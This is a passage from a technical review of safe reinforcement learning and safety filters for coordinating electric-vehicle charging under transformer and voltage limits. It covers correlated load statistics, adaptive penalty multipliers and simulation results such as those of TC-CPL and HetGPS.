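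Fu and Dubey compared their policy with a plan that applies the cap only to the average fleet, using 500 random trials for each fleet size. The table shows the share of trials that exceeded the cap at the worst time step and how much reward the policy with a margin loses.

| Vehicles | Above the cap, average-only plan | Above the cap, plan with margin | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 6% | 8% |
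| 100 | 52% | 8% | 6% |
| 200 | 51% | 7% | 4% |

The average-only plan has exactly half the cars charging fast in every step, because any unused allowance would reduce the reward. This puts the plan right at the cap, where a larger fleet does not help prevent it from going over. In a second test, with robots passing through narrow openings, the same kind of plan exceeded its congestion limit in 38% of trials with 10 robots and 47% with 100.

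With 100 cars, the plan with a margin lets about 42% charge fast. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If each car independently has a 42% chance of charging fast, the share that does so has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.53 gives about 7.5 points, almost exactly the distance from 42% to the cap. The margin shrinks as the fleet grows, so the lost reward shrinks too.

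In the smallest fleet, the average-only plan exceeded the cap in 45% of trials at its worst step, and the new policy did so in 27%. That is within the allowed 30%, but the policy fell 13 percentage points short of the margin that the approximate formulas require. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a given variance, including the worst case, so a policy can fail the calculation and still stay within the limit in trials. The bound's conservatism also explains why the larger fleets exceeded the cap much less often than the allowed 30%. If the load were normally distributed, a margin of 1.53 standard deviations would leave it above the cap about 6% of the time, which is close to the rate in those fleets' trials.

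An operator would be unlikely to accept a 30% chance of overload in each interval. If the allowed chance were 1%, Cantelli's inequality would support only about 15% of 100 independent cars charging fast on average, compared with 42% at a 30% chance. Assuming a normal distribution would raise the 15% to about 39%. Much of the reduction at strict limits would come from the inequality, and better knowledge of the distribution could recover it.

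The guarantee also applies to each step separately. If each of twelve steps had an independent 8% chance of overload, 63% of charging sessions would have at least one overload. The method needs a known model of how the cars charge. It computes a policy from that model in under 15 seconds on a laptop, so it is closer to planning than to the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

### When chargers vary together

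All of these margins depend on the vehicles making their random choices independently of one another once they know the state of the fleet. Fu and Dubey leave to future work disturbances that affect every vehicle at once. Such disturbances are common on a feeder because the chargers share prices, weather and often software.

Their effect follows from the variance of a sum. Let $X_i$ be 1 if charger $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, let $p$ be the probability that it is on, and let $P$ be its power. The fleet of $N$ chargers draws $L=P\sum_i X_i$, and

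$$\operatorname{Var}(L)=P^2\Big[\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)\Big]$$

Each of the $N$ variances is $p(1-p)$. If every pair of chargers has the same correlation $\rho$, each of the $N(N-1)$ covariances is $\rho\,p(1-p)$. So

$$\operatorname{Var}(L)=P^2\,N\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

For 1,000 chargers of 7 kW, each on with a probability of 0.4, the mean total load is 2,800 kW. If the chargers are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is 108 kW. With a correlation of only 0.05, the bracket grows from 1 to about 51 and the standard deviation to 774 kW. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice between two chargers, but its effect adds up over the fleet's almost half a million pairs.

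Dividing the standard deviation by the mean $PNp$ shows what happens as the fleet grows:

$$\frac{\sigma_L}{PNp}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[\frac{1}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\rho\Big]}$$

As the fleet grows, the first term in the bracket approaches zero, but the second approaches $\rho$. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean for chargers that are on 40% of the time.

| Chargers | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
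|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| 100 | 12 | 17 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 12 | 27 |

With a correlation of 0.05 between chargers, the total draw of even ten thousand chargers varies as much, relative to its average, as that of twenty independent ones. For 1,000 chargers, Cantelli's inequality guarantees at most a 10% chance of overload with a cap of about 3,130 kW if they are independent and 5,120 kW if they are correlated. The most that all 1,000 can draw together is 7,000 kW.

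The same formula shows why a coordinator helps so much. If the coordinator always turns on exactly 400 of the 1,000 chargers, each active charger makes the others slightly less likely to be on. The correlation between any two chargers is then −1/999, so the bracket is zero and the load does not vary.

Grid planners also rely on variation that averages out. Velander's formula, which several European operators use, predicts a customer's or group's peak load from its energy use $E$ as $\alpha E+\beta\sqrt E$. The square-root term grows more slowly than the group, as the standard deviation of a sum of independent loads does. Shi, Heres and Tindemans (2025), in *Scalable quantile predictions of peak loads for non-residential customer segments*, note that one explanation of the formula treats loads as independent draws from a normal distribution, which they seldom are. Earlier researchers reported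 better predictions for groups after adding a term for the correlation between customers.

### One price and many chargers

An ordinary shared price signal can produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose all 1,000 chargers read the same price, which is high half the time and low the other half. Each charger has a 29% chance of being on at the high price and a 51% chance at the low price, and at any given price the chargers decide independently. The average is still 40%, and the correlation between any two chargers is 0.05. At the low price the fleet draws about 3,570 kW. If the headroom were set using a margin of 1.53 standard deviations, calculated as if the chargers were independent, it would be 2,966 kW. The fleet would exceed it by about 600 kW, or 20%, almost every time the price was low.

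A second fleet can have the same average and correlation but behave quite differently. In 30 of every 31 intervals, each charger is on with a probability of 38%, and the fleet draws about 2,660 kW. In the remaining interval, a very low price or a software fault turns every charger on at once, and the fleet draws 7,000 kW. Such overloads are much rarer than the first fleet's but far more likely to melt a fuse. Cantelli's inequality, which greatly overestimated the headroom needed for independent cars, is almost exact here. For an allowed probability of one in 31, it gives a headroom of 7,040 kW.

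*Optimal control of mean-field limit of multiagent systems* (2025) treats such shared disturbances mathematically. In the limit of a very large population, the agents become independent once the disturbance is known. An operator of the first fleet who knows the price could therefore plan for each price separately. At the low price the mean is 3,570 kW but the standard deviation is only 111 kW, so the margin can be small again. But someone has to identify every shared influence and find out how the chargers respond to each.

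Charging simulations give some idea of how strong the shared influence can be. *ev-flow* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial charging data, reports that 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that charge as soon as they plug in reach a joint peak of only about a quarter of the sum of their individual peaks. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* simulates 100 German households, half of them with a car that charges and discharges to minimise the bill at hourly prices. If the cars' demand does not affect the price, all these cars charge at full power at once in dozens of hours of the year, and the households' joint peak rises from 30% to 66% of the sum of their individual peaks.

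That simulation holds the price fixed, as do 34 of the 38 simulation studies the paper reviews. After an adjustment for the electricity the cars add, the import peak rises by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% when charging raises the wholesale price. But if only a quarter of local grids have so many cars, the import peak in those grids rises by about three quarters, even when charging raises the wholesale price.

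Data from real homes are consistent with this. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 British households whose aggregator moved each car's charging into the cheap hours of its owner's tariff. They then fed the data into computer models of two networks, with 120 and 205 households. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, a new peak at around one in the morning exceeded the evening peak. In the most extreme cases it was 2.4 to 4 times as high, depending on the network. The cars' distance from the transformer made almost no difference to these results, because the new peak came from cars charging at the same time. The overloads occurred only in simulation, and the aggregator's software followed tariffs instead of a learned policy.

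### Why tests of one charger do not add up

Copies of a learned policy can be even more closely linked. Many trained policies always choose the same action for the same inputs. If a thousand copies read the same price and their other inputs are similar, their decisions can have a correlation close to 1, and the fleet behaves like one 7,000 kW charger. Any mistake in the policy then appears at every charger at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail at once because they share a fault, an input or a design. Random choices weaken the link only if each charger draws its own random numbers, since copies that start from the same random seed still make the same choices when their inputs match.

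A charger tested alone could be on 40% of the time whether it belongs to the independent fleet, the fleet with two prices or the fleet that occasionally switches on completely. Engineers cannot tell the three apart from the charger's total running time, however long the test lasts. They would have to record how its behaviour changes with each shared signal, or run many copies together and measure their total load. Running a thousand chargers for a night on one price is closer to one test of the fleet than to a thousand.

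Measuring this takes a long time when signals are rare. If every charger turns on in one interval in 31, and the intervals are independent, engineers need to observe 92 intervals for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the trigger is a price that occurs on about one day a year, they need three years. They can save time by giving all the copies unusual prices at once in a simulation, but this covers only the shared signals they think to include.

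## Simulation studies that teach the limit during training

A policy learns to avoid overloads only if they lower its score during training. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the score for every kilowatt above the cap. Choosing the size of the penalty is hard, and many training methods exist mainly to find it automatically.

### A fixed penalty

Suppose a charging site has bought 60 kW for the next interval, but its transformer has only 40 kW of headroom. The policy loses points for the squared gap between the purchased power and the power $P$ that the cars draw. It also pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each kilowatt above the headroom:

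$$\text{score}=-(60-P)^2-\lambda\max\{P-40,\,0\}$$

Without a penalty, the best choice is 60 kW. With a penalty of 10 it is 55 kW, still 15 kW over the limit. Only a penalty of 40 or more removes the overload. If the headroom were 50 kW, a penalty of 20 would be enough. The penalty needed depends on how much the site gains by exceeding the limit, which changes with the headroom, the purchased power and the number of cars waiting.

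A very high penalty would do no harm in this example, because the policy could stop at exactly 40 kW. A real policy cannot predict exactly how much power the cars will accept, and its actions vary randomly during training. If every breach of the cap carries a very high penalty, the policy learns to stay well below the cap and leaves cars undercharged. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL*, describe the same dilemma for buses that must not run out of charge, where too high a penalty distorts learning and too low a penalty leaves frequent violations.

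### A penalty that adjusts itself

An adaptive multiplier replaces this guesswork with feedback. The training program runs the policy for a batch of simulated days, measures the average cost $C$, compares it with the budget $d$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The program then continues training at the new price. The congestion price of Ardakanian and colleagues follows almost the same formula, but their chargers respond to it in operation. A training multiplier disappears when training ends, so no price rises to stop overloads that appear afterwards.

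Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and that it tends to overshoot. A policy needs many updates to respond to a higher multiplier, and the multiplier keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the violations stop, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls, and the violations return. Stooke and colleagues damp this cycle by adding terms that respond to the current violation and to its trend.

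Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues adopt the term for the current violation. If $v_n$ is the average overload in batch $n$, in kilowatt-hours a day above the target, their rule is

$$\Xi_n=\Xi_{n-1}+K_i v_n,\qquad \lambda_n=\Xi_n+K_p v_n$$

with both values kept between zero and an upper limit. In their standard setting $K_i$ is 2, $K_p$ is 5 and $\Xi$ starts at 10. If the first batch averages 2 kWh of overload a day, $\Xi$ rises to 14 and the multiplier jumps to 24. If the next batch has no overload, the multiplier drops straight back to 14.

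### Why zero overload has no ordinary price

If the budget for transformer overload is, say, 0.5 kWh a day, the multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it. The multiplier can settle at a value where these changes balance, which economists call a shadow price. This value measures how much reward the site would gain if it could overload the transformer slightly more. The theory usually requires Slater's condition, that at least one policy keeps overload strictly below the budget.

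With a budget of zero, the violation $v_n$ is never negative, because no policy can have less than zero overload. The multiplier $\Xi$ can therefore rise but never fall, and it stops rising when the overloads cease. In the example with 40 kW of headroom, every multiplier from 40 upwards produces the same behaviour, so the final value depends mostly on how many overloads happened early in training. If rare overloads continue, $\Xi$ rises slowly until it reaches its upper limit.

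The multiplier also keeps rising if the policy cannot bring the excess to zero. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues train their policy to correct the commands of an existing dispatcher that ignores transformer limits. In one variant, the policy could change each command by at most a quarter of its full range. On the larger of their two sites, the excess above the training limit was still 4.24 kWh a day when the policy reduced every command as far as it could. The multiplier climbed towards its upper limit without reducing this excess.

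Allowing a small overload keeps the multiplier finite. Qi and colleagues include such a tolerance, and they assume Slater's condition when they prove that the multiplier method can come close to the best constrained policy. When Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tried a tolerance of 0.5 kWh a day on their smaller site, service and tracking improved, but the share of overloaded days rose from 0.7% to 5%. With only two training runs, this increase could be chance.

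### Several learners and one overload

Training becomes harder if every car has its own learner, because each learner's environment changes as the others learn. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 cars behind a transformer that can charge only some of them at once. Electricity is cheapest when solar output is highest, so the cars compete for the same hours. Half the cars use a simple method that estimates the value of each time slot and assumes these values do not drift, and the other half use PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

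The simple learners soon found a good schedule when 30% of the cars could charge at once. Their results then got worse as the PPO cars learned to work around them, even though the transformer and the pattern of prices stayed the same. The PPO cars needed about 500 simulated days to overtake the simple learners. A test in the first month would have led to the wrong choice of method and would not have predicted how either half of the fleet behaved a year later.

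A common penalty also makes it hard for each learner to work out its own part in an overload. If twenty 7 kW chargers are each on 40% of the time, independently of one another, and they overload the feeder, all twenty receive the penalty, including those that were off. One charger's choice changes the load by 7 kW, while the choices of the other nineteen typically move it by 15 kW. In a fleet of 1,000, the others typically move it by 108 kW. Each learner therefore needs a great many examples to find the effect of its own action.

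One remedy is to divide the blame by influence. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, calculate how strongly each agent's action affects the worst violation in a simulated run, by differentiating through the simulator's equations. If $z_i$ is the strength of agent $i$'s influence and the shared cost at that moment is $c$, each of the $N$ agents receives

$$c_i=N\,c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}$$

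The average over the agents is still $c$, so the total penalty does not change. In one test that resembles a feeder, six city districts control how many cars they send into a shared centre, which should hold no more than about 8,800. Two existing methods that penalise every agent equally completed 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips as an unconstrained learner. The new method completed 71.4% as many, and all three reduced overcrowding to a similar level. The methods also count violations differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the blame.

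An extra kilowatt from any charger adds one kilowatt to a transformer's load, so dividing responsibility by influence alone would give almost equal shares. Influence would be more useful for voltage, where location matters. For a transformer, it is better to consider which cars lose least by waiting. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) keep a common multiplier for the total but learn how to share its effect among agents that give up different amounts of reward. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, including the building energy simulator CityLearn, average welfare was up to 29% higher than with equal penalties or separate multipliers. Costs in the grid task stayed within budget.

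Separate multipliers also have a drawback, because agents with different multipliers pursue different goals. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each agent adjust a multiplier from its own observations, then averages the multipliers so that the whole team uses the same value.

### One policy for a whole site

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues avoid the problem of blame by training one policy for all the ports. Their method, Transformer-Constrained Charging Policy Learning (TC-CPL), starts from the site's existing dispatcher, Round-Robin, which charges cars in turn to match the purchased power. The program stores about a thousand simulated days of Round-Robin's decisions as examples. The policy then learns a correction to each command, which in the standard version can be large enough to replace the command entirely.

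Separate multipliers set the penalties for overload and undercharging. Undercharging is measured by satisfaction, which is a car's charge at departure as a share of a full battery. Training uses stricter limits than operation, with 5% less transformer capacity and a required average satisfaction of 98% instead of 95%.

The smaller site has 20 ports on the 42 kW transformer and serves 6 to 21 cars a day. The larger is a district with 600 ports and about 1,000 charging sessions a day, simulated on a model of a Dutch network whose 122 substations have limits from 95 to 760 kW. For each site, the researchers trained five policies from different random seeds and tested all of them on the same 100 days. They compared TC-CPL with Round-Robin, with a rule that charges every car as fast as possible, and with two learners, DDPG and PPO, rewarded only for following the purchased power. They also tested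 constrained policy optimisation and a version of TC-CPL with fixed multipliers. As a reference, they used an optimiser given the whole day's data in advance.

These are the results for the district.

| Controller | Overload (kWh/day) | Overloaded days (%) | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Satisfaction (%) | Tracking error (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 3.98 | 76.0 | 11,919 | 99.7 | 5,727 |
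| Round-Robin | 3.59 | 77.0 | 9,891 | 95.9 | 3,411 |
| DDPG | 1.33 | 54.8 | 6,370 | 82.3 | 7,756 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 59.0 | 5,846 | 84.5 | 7,502 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.0041 | 3.4 | 1,269 | 68.6 | 12,036 |
| TC-CPL, fixed multipliers | 0.0019 | 0.6 | 11,514 | 98.8 | 2,526 |
| TC-CPL | 0.0017 | 0.4 | 11,510 | 98.9 | 2,494 |
| Optimiser with hindsight | 0 | 0 | 11,740 | 99.4 | 1,562 |

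TC-CPL almost eliminated the overload and also delivered 16% more energy than Round-Robin, with a 27% smaller tracking error. The overload it removed was modest, however. Round-Robin exceeded a substation's limit in 200 quarter-hours over the 100 days, by about 7 kW on average. That is an average of two quarter-hours a day across the many substations, which is enough for most days to count as overloaded. TC-CPL exceeded a limit in only two quarter-hours over 500 test days, by at most 3.2 kW, or 1.35%.

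The small site is harder, because the cap restricts charging much more often.

| Controller | Overload (kWh/day) | Overloaded days (%) | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Satisfaction (%) | Tracking error (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 5.23 | 63.0 | 130.9 | 99.8 | 143.0 |
| Round-Robin | 1.86 | 49.0 | 122.7 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| DDPG | 5.58 | 67.6 | 129.9 | 99.5 | 129.6 |
| PPO | 0.31 | 18.0 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 151.0 |
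| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 12.4 | 69.1 | 210.8 |
| TC-CPL, fixed multipliers | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 116.9 | 97.5 | 123.5 |
| TC-CPL | 0.0014 | 0.6 | 122.4 | 98.5 | 122.2 |
| Optimiser with hindsight | 0 | 0 | 128.5 | 99.4 | 94.2 |

Here Round-Robin's worst excess was 19.3 kW, or 46% of the transformer's rating, and TC-CPL's was 1.6 kW. The loading guide for transformers allows 1.5 times the rated current if temperatures permit, so even Round-Robin's worst quarter-hour might not have damaged the winding, although a fuse or relay could tolerate less overload.

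TC-CPL followed the purchased power 22% less closely than Round-Robin on this site. The cap accounts for little of that, since the optimiser with hindsight avoided all overloads and still had a smaller error than Round-Robin. Round-Robin kept most of its advantage after the researchers added a simple correction that removed its overloads. An operator who mainly cares about tracking might prefer the corrected Round-Robin, although it serves drivers slightly less well.

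### Good scores from bad controllers

Constrained policy optimisation had no overload on the small site because it hardly charged the cars. It delivered a tenth of Round-Robin's energy, and 94% of cars left with less than 95% charge. Average satisfaction still reached 69%, but only because the cars arrived partly charged. The method limits how far each update may change the policy, and looks for the change that most improves the reward while keeping the expected overload within a budget. If no change that small can meet the budget, it takes a recovery step, which reduces overload and ignores the reward. This can easily happen when the budget is zero and the policy still causes some overload. All 123 updates in each district run were recovery steps, as were at least 89 of 123 in each run on the small site. The researchers also gave the policy no reward for satisfied drivers, and they attribute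 its poor service to this set-up, not to the method.

DDPG failed in the opposite way. It achieved the highest return on the small site, which would have made it look like the most successful learner on a graph of reward, but that return measures only tracking. DDPG overloaded the transformer on two days out of three, and by more energy than the rule that charges every car as fast as possible did.

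TC-CPL also causes overloads while it learns. In the first batch of training days, it overloaded transformers at both sites, and at the small site it overloaded them more than Round-Robin did. The stored examples give it a sensible starting point but don't prevent it from trying actions that cause overloads. Training also requires each car's charge at departure. For both reasons, the researchers conclude that training should be done in simulation.

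### When hand-set prices do as well

On the district, the version with fixed multipliers was statistically indistinguishable from the self-adjusting one. The researchers set the multipliers to 100 for overload and 50 for undercharging, without tuning them. On the small site, they also tried other fixed pairs, with shorter training runs and only two or three seeds each.

| Overload price | Undercharging price | Overload (kWh/day) | Overloaded days (%) | Energy delivered (kWh/day) |
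|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.011 | 4.0 | 119.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.051 | 27.0 | 118.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.000 | 0.0 | 109.6 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 92.1 |
| Self-adjusting, ends at 54 | Self-adjusting | 0.003 | 0.7 | 114.7 |

The pair of 10 and 5 gave better service and tracking than the self-adjusting multipliers, and the difference in overload was within the noise. However, raising the undercharging penalty tenfold caused overloads on 27% of days.

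A rough calculation suggests why. Each kilowatt-hour of overload lowers the training score by the overload penalty weight divided by the combined rating of the site's chargers, which is 222 kW on the small site. With a weight of 10, that is 0.045 points. An extra kilowatt-hour fills 2% of a 50 kWh battery, which raises average satisfaction by 0.15 percentage points on a day with 13 cars. With an undercharging penalty weight of 50, that adds 0.077 points, so overloading the transformer to charge the car improves the score. In the actual runs, however, the extra overload did not improve service, so the policies did not gain these points.

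On the district, the chargers' combined rating is 3,326 kW, and each kilowatt-hour of overload loses 0.003 points. With 1,050 cars, the extra charge gains only 0.00095 points, about a third as much. The same two reward weights therefore discourage overload on the district but encourage it on the other site. The self-adjusting rule worked on both sites with one setting, which is its main practical advantage.

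Other short runs on the small site show which parts of the design matter. Without information about the transformer's limit and household load, the policy delivered about half as much energy. When it had that information but used an ordinary neural network, which does not group the ports by transformer, it caused overloads on 38% of days. The stored examples and the link to Round-Robin had no measurable benefit in the standard version, and removing the link improved satisfaction. Training without the 5% margin still gave only 0.015 kWh of overload a day, so most of the improvement came from learning.

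### Other fleets and other limits

Studies with similar titles often enforce a different limit. In the simulation by Rate and colleagues, the shared limit is the number of cars that can charge at once. If too many try, the simulator disconnects the excess at random, so the transformer can never overload. Poor coordination instead causes some cars to leave without enough charge.

The average car in that study needs about 1.7 hours of charging at 22 kW and stays for at least seven hours. When the transformer can serve six of the twenty cars at once, charging all of them takes about 5.6 hours, so most failures at that capacity happen because the cars don't take turns. The worst method was a rule that always picks the cheapest hours. PPO and two related methods had fewer failures than the simple learner when the transformer could serve between 20% and 50% of the cars, but the simple learner did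 better at high capacity.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, study a virtual power plant, a group of devices that one company runs together. The plant has four stations with ten chargers each, on a model network with 33 connection points. Each station has its own policy, which receives voltage and load readings only from the station's own connection point and the neighbouring ones. The study limits voltage to within 5% of nominal and sets no cap on any transformer.

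In 100 test runs, the average violation was 0.0042 of nominal voltage per five-minute step, 31% less than the best of three other learners and 55% less than the worst. Huang and colleagues do not report how many days had a violation, so their result cannot be compared with TC-CPL's 0.4%. They also use one multiplier for voltage violations and unmet charging demand combined, so a policy can meet the budget by serving drivers better while voltage gets worse.

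Qi and colleagues simulated 6 buses with 3 chargers and 20 buses with 10 chargers. The simulation prevents more buses from charging than there are chargers, and the learned constraint is that no battery should fall below 20%. Each charger can draw 120 kW, but the depot has no power cap, so ten chargers could draw 1.2 MW. A fixed penalty left violations on 8.9% of test days with the small fleet and 13.0% with the large one. Adaptive multipliers reduced this to 0.8% and 1.1%, at a slightly lower operating cost.

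| Simulated fleet | Limit | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ports, one transformer | Feeder cap of 42 kW | 0.6% of days |
| 600 ports, 122 substations | Feeder caps of 95 to 760 kW | 0.4% of days |
| 20 independent cars | Number of cars charging at once | None possible, but some cars miss their charge |
| 40 chargers at four stations | Voltage within 5% of nominal | 0.0042 of nominal voltage per step, on average |
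| 6 buses, 3 chargers | Battery above 20% | 0.8% of days |
| 20 buses, 10 chargers | Battery above 20% | 1.1% of days |

Only TC-CPL's results are direct evidence about learning a feeder cap. The bus study supports adaptive multipliers in general, but its limit is a battery floor, which each bus can check for itself.

### How much a low violation rate proves

TC-CPL's 0.4% rate on the district is two overloaded days in 500. The reported spread between training runs implies that both days came from one of the five trained policies and that the other four had none. An operator would install one policy, not the average of five. Even if a policy had no overloads in 100 independent days, its daily chance of overload could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or about 11 overloaded days a year.

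In the bus study, too, nearly all the violations occurred in one of three runs, a pattern that an average over the year would hide. Each run was tested on a different four months of the year. A conventional planning method, which involves no training, also did worst on the same four months, so the season is a more likely cause than bad luck in training.

Simulating more days can narrow the statistical uncertainty with little effort. If a policy got through 3,000 days without an overload, the daily chance of one would be at most about 0.1%. But this figure holds only for days like those in the simulator. TC-CPL's simulator gives the policy the exact household load for the interval it is about to schedule, and the district's demand-response event is the same every day. The simulator also counts only the power that enters the batteries, although the transformer must supply up to 5% more because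 of charging losses. The training margin is just large enough to cover that difference. With the losses included, Round-Robin's overload on the small site rises from 1.86 to 2.13 kWh a day.

A simulation can still rule out a controller that breaks the cap even under these favourable conditions. It can also rank the others if the comparison includes delivered energy and the size of the largest overload. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues would use TC-CPL only with reliable measurements in every interval and retraining when a site's layout or load changes. Where even small overloads are unacceptable, they would also require a layer that corrects the policy's commands before they reach the chargers.

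## Simulation studies that correct the fleet's actions at run time

A safety filter is a separate layer that checks the policy's proposals before they reach the chargers, because the policy may be wrong. In every control interval, the policy proposes a power for each charger, and the filter predicts the effect from measurements and a model of the grid. If the predicted result is within the limits, the filter passes the proposal on unchanged. Otherwise it changes or replaces the proposal.

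As with a reservation ledger, the safety argument then depends on the layer, which can be a few lines of arithmetic, rather than on the policy. It still holds if the policy is badly trained or runs on a day unlike any in its training. But the layer needs correct measurements, an adequate model and a safe alternative to the proposed action.

### Scaling requests to fit the headroom

A transformer's cap is the easiest limit to enforce this way, because only the total matters. Suppose the policy requests power $u_i\ge 0$ for charger $i$ and the headroom is $H$. The layer multiplies every request by the same factor:

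$$s=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{H}{\sum_i u_i}\Big\}$$

If the requests fit within the headroom, $s$ is 1 and nothing changes. If they do not, the scaled requests add up to exactly the headroom, whatever the policy requested:

$$\sum_i s\,u_i=\frac{H}{\sum_i u_i}\sum_i u_i=H$$

For example, if households use 20 kW of a 42 kW transformer's capacity, 22 kW is left for charging. Four cars request 11, 11, 6 and 5 kW, or 33 kW in all. Each request is scaled by two thirds, so the cars receive about 7.3, 7.3, 4 and 3.3 kW.

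When several caps apply to a charger, the layer can calculate a factor for each cap and use the smallest. Chargers that can only be on or off need a different rule. If three 11 kW chargers request power and the headroom is 22 kW, the layer has to keep one of them off.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues added an optional layer of this kind to TC-CPL, their policy trained to avoid overloads. A car may draw less than its command but never more, so the load from charging cannot exceed the headroom. The layer also counts commands to empty ports, so an error about which ports are in use can waste headroom but cannot cause an overload. Some waste is unavoidable even without such errors. If the first car in the example is nearly full and takes 2 kW instead of 7.3, about 5 kW stays unused until the next interval.

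They tested the layer on their 42 kW transformer, using policies that had completed a fifth of the usual training. It removed every overload for these policies and for Round-Robin, a hand-written rule that ignores the transformer's limit. The learned policies lost 0.035% of their delivered energy, or about 0.04 kWh a day. Round-Robin lost 1.9%, or about 2.3 kWh, which is more than the 1.86 kWh of overload it had caused. Unused headroom probably accounts for some of the difference.

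As in the training studies, the simulator supplied the exact household load. If households used 3 kW more than the figure given to the layer, the transformer could exceed its cap by 3 kW. The layer can hold back a margin for such errors, but the margin was zero in the test.

### What the learned policy still adds

The layer protects the transformer even if the policy has not learned the cap, so a learned policy should be compared with a simple rule behind the same layer. On the 42 kW transformer, adding the layer raised Round-Robin's tracking error only from 100 to 102 kWh a day and lowered its average satisfaction from 97.4% to 97.1%. Round-Robin still followed the purchased power more closely than TC-CPL and served drivers only slightly less well. A site like this could get most of the benefit from a hand-written rule and the scaling formula.

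The case for learning is stronger on the 600-port district, where TC-CPL delivered 16% more energy than Round-Robin. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues did not test the layer there, but Round-Robin's overload was very small relative to the energy it delivered, so correcting it would probably leave TC-CPL's advantage intact.

A policy trained to stay within the cap can also protect the transformer if the layer fails. If a software fault switched the layer off at the small site, TC-CPL would still rarely overload the transformer, while Round-Robin would do so on about half of all days. However, the two protections are not independent, because the policy and the layer use the same figure for household load, and one faulty meter could give both the wrong value.

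### Correcting voltage, where location matters

Scaling every request equally is a poor way to correct voltage, because some chargers affect the problem much more than others. On a feeder that branches without loops, a simplified linear model gives the effect of each charger. If $v_b$ is the squared voltage at point $b$ and $p_i$ the power that charger $i$ draws, then

$$\frac{\partial v_b}{\partial p_i}=-2\sum_{e}r_e$$

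where the sum covers the resistances $r_e$ of the line sections that lie on both the path to $b$ and the path to the charger. A charger therefore affects a house more if the two share more of the line from the substation.

Suppose charger A is halfway along a line and charger B is at the end. Each kilowatt drawn at A lowers the voltage at the end of the line by 0.1% of nominal, and each kilowatt at B lowers it by 0.2%. If both draw 10 kW and the end voltage is 94% of nominal, the layer has to raise it by one percentage point to reach the 95% lower limit. Cutting both chargers equally takes 3.3 kW from each, or 6.7 kW in total. The correction with the smallest sum of squared cuts is proportional to each charger's effect, so it takes 2 kW from A and 4 kW from B. Cutting only B would require the smallest total cut, 5 kW, but only B's driver would lose power.

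*HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this linear model to set the direction of each correction and a learned model to limit its size. Every hour, a shared policy proposes how much each car should charge or discharge. A simple check adds the proposal's estimated effect to the last measured voltages. If the voltage at any house with a car would be outside the 5% band around nominal, the filter corrects the proposal.

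A neural network then predicts the voltages across the grid. The filter takes the excess that 95% of the cars' connection points stay below, calculates the same figure from the simple check, and uses the larger of the two as the risk $r$. This sets the authority $\Delta$, which is the most that any charger's command may change, as a fraction of its rated power:

$$\Delta=0.20+0.15\cdot\min\Big\{1,\ \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r-0.005}{0.075}\Big\}\Big\}$$

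A risk of 0.0425 (4.25% of nominal voltage) gives an authority of 0.275, or about 3 kW for an 11 kW charger. In the example with A and B, the filter could then cut each charger by at most 3 kW, which would raise the voltage to 94.9%, still slightly below the limit.

The filter worked worse when the learned model also chose the direction. On the smallest network, with both versions limited to changes of 30% of rated power, violations were 1.6% with the physical direction and 7.1% with the learned direction. The policy kept more of its reward with the learned direction, though, because the filter corrected less.

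### What the filter achieved in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested five nested parts of a model based on a real Australian feeder, with an electric car at every household. They trained three policies for each part and ran each policy on the same 100 days, first without the voltage filter, then with the authority fixed at 0.35, and then with the adjustable authority. The table counts each house once per hour and gives the share of those counts with a violation.

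| Cars | No filter (%) | Fixed authority (%) | Adjustable authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.74 | 2.68 | 3.44 |
| 664 | 6.95 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| 1,236 | 6.38 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 2,239 | 5.03 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3,218 | 3.93 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

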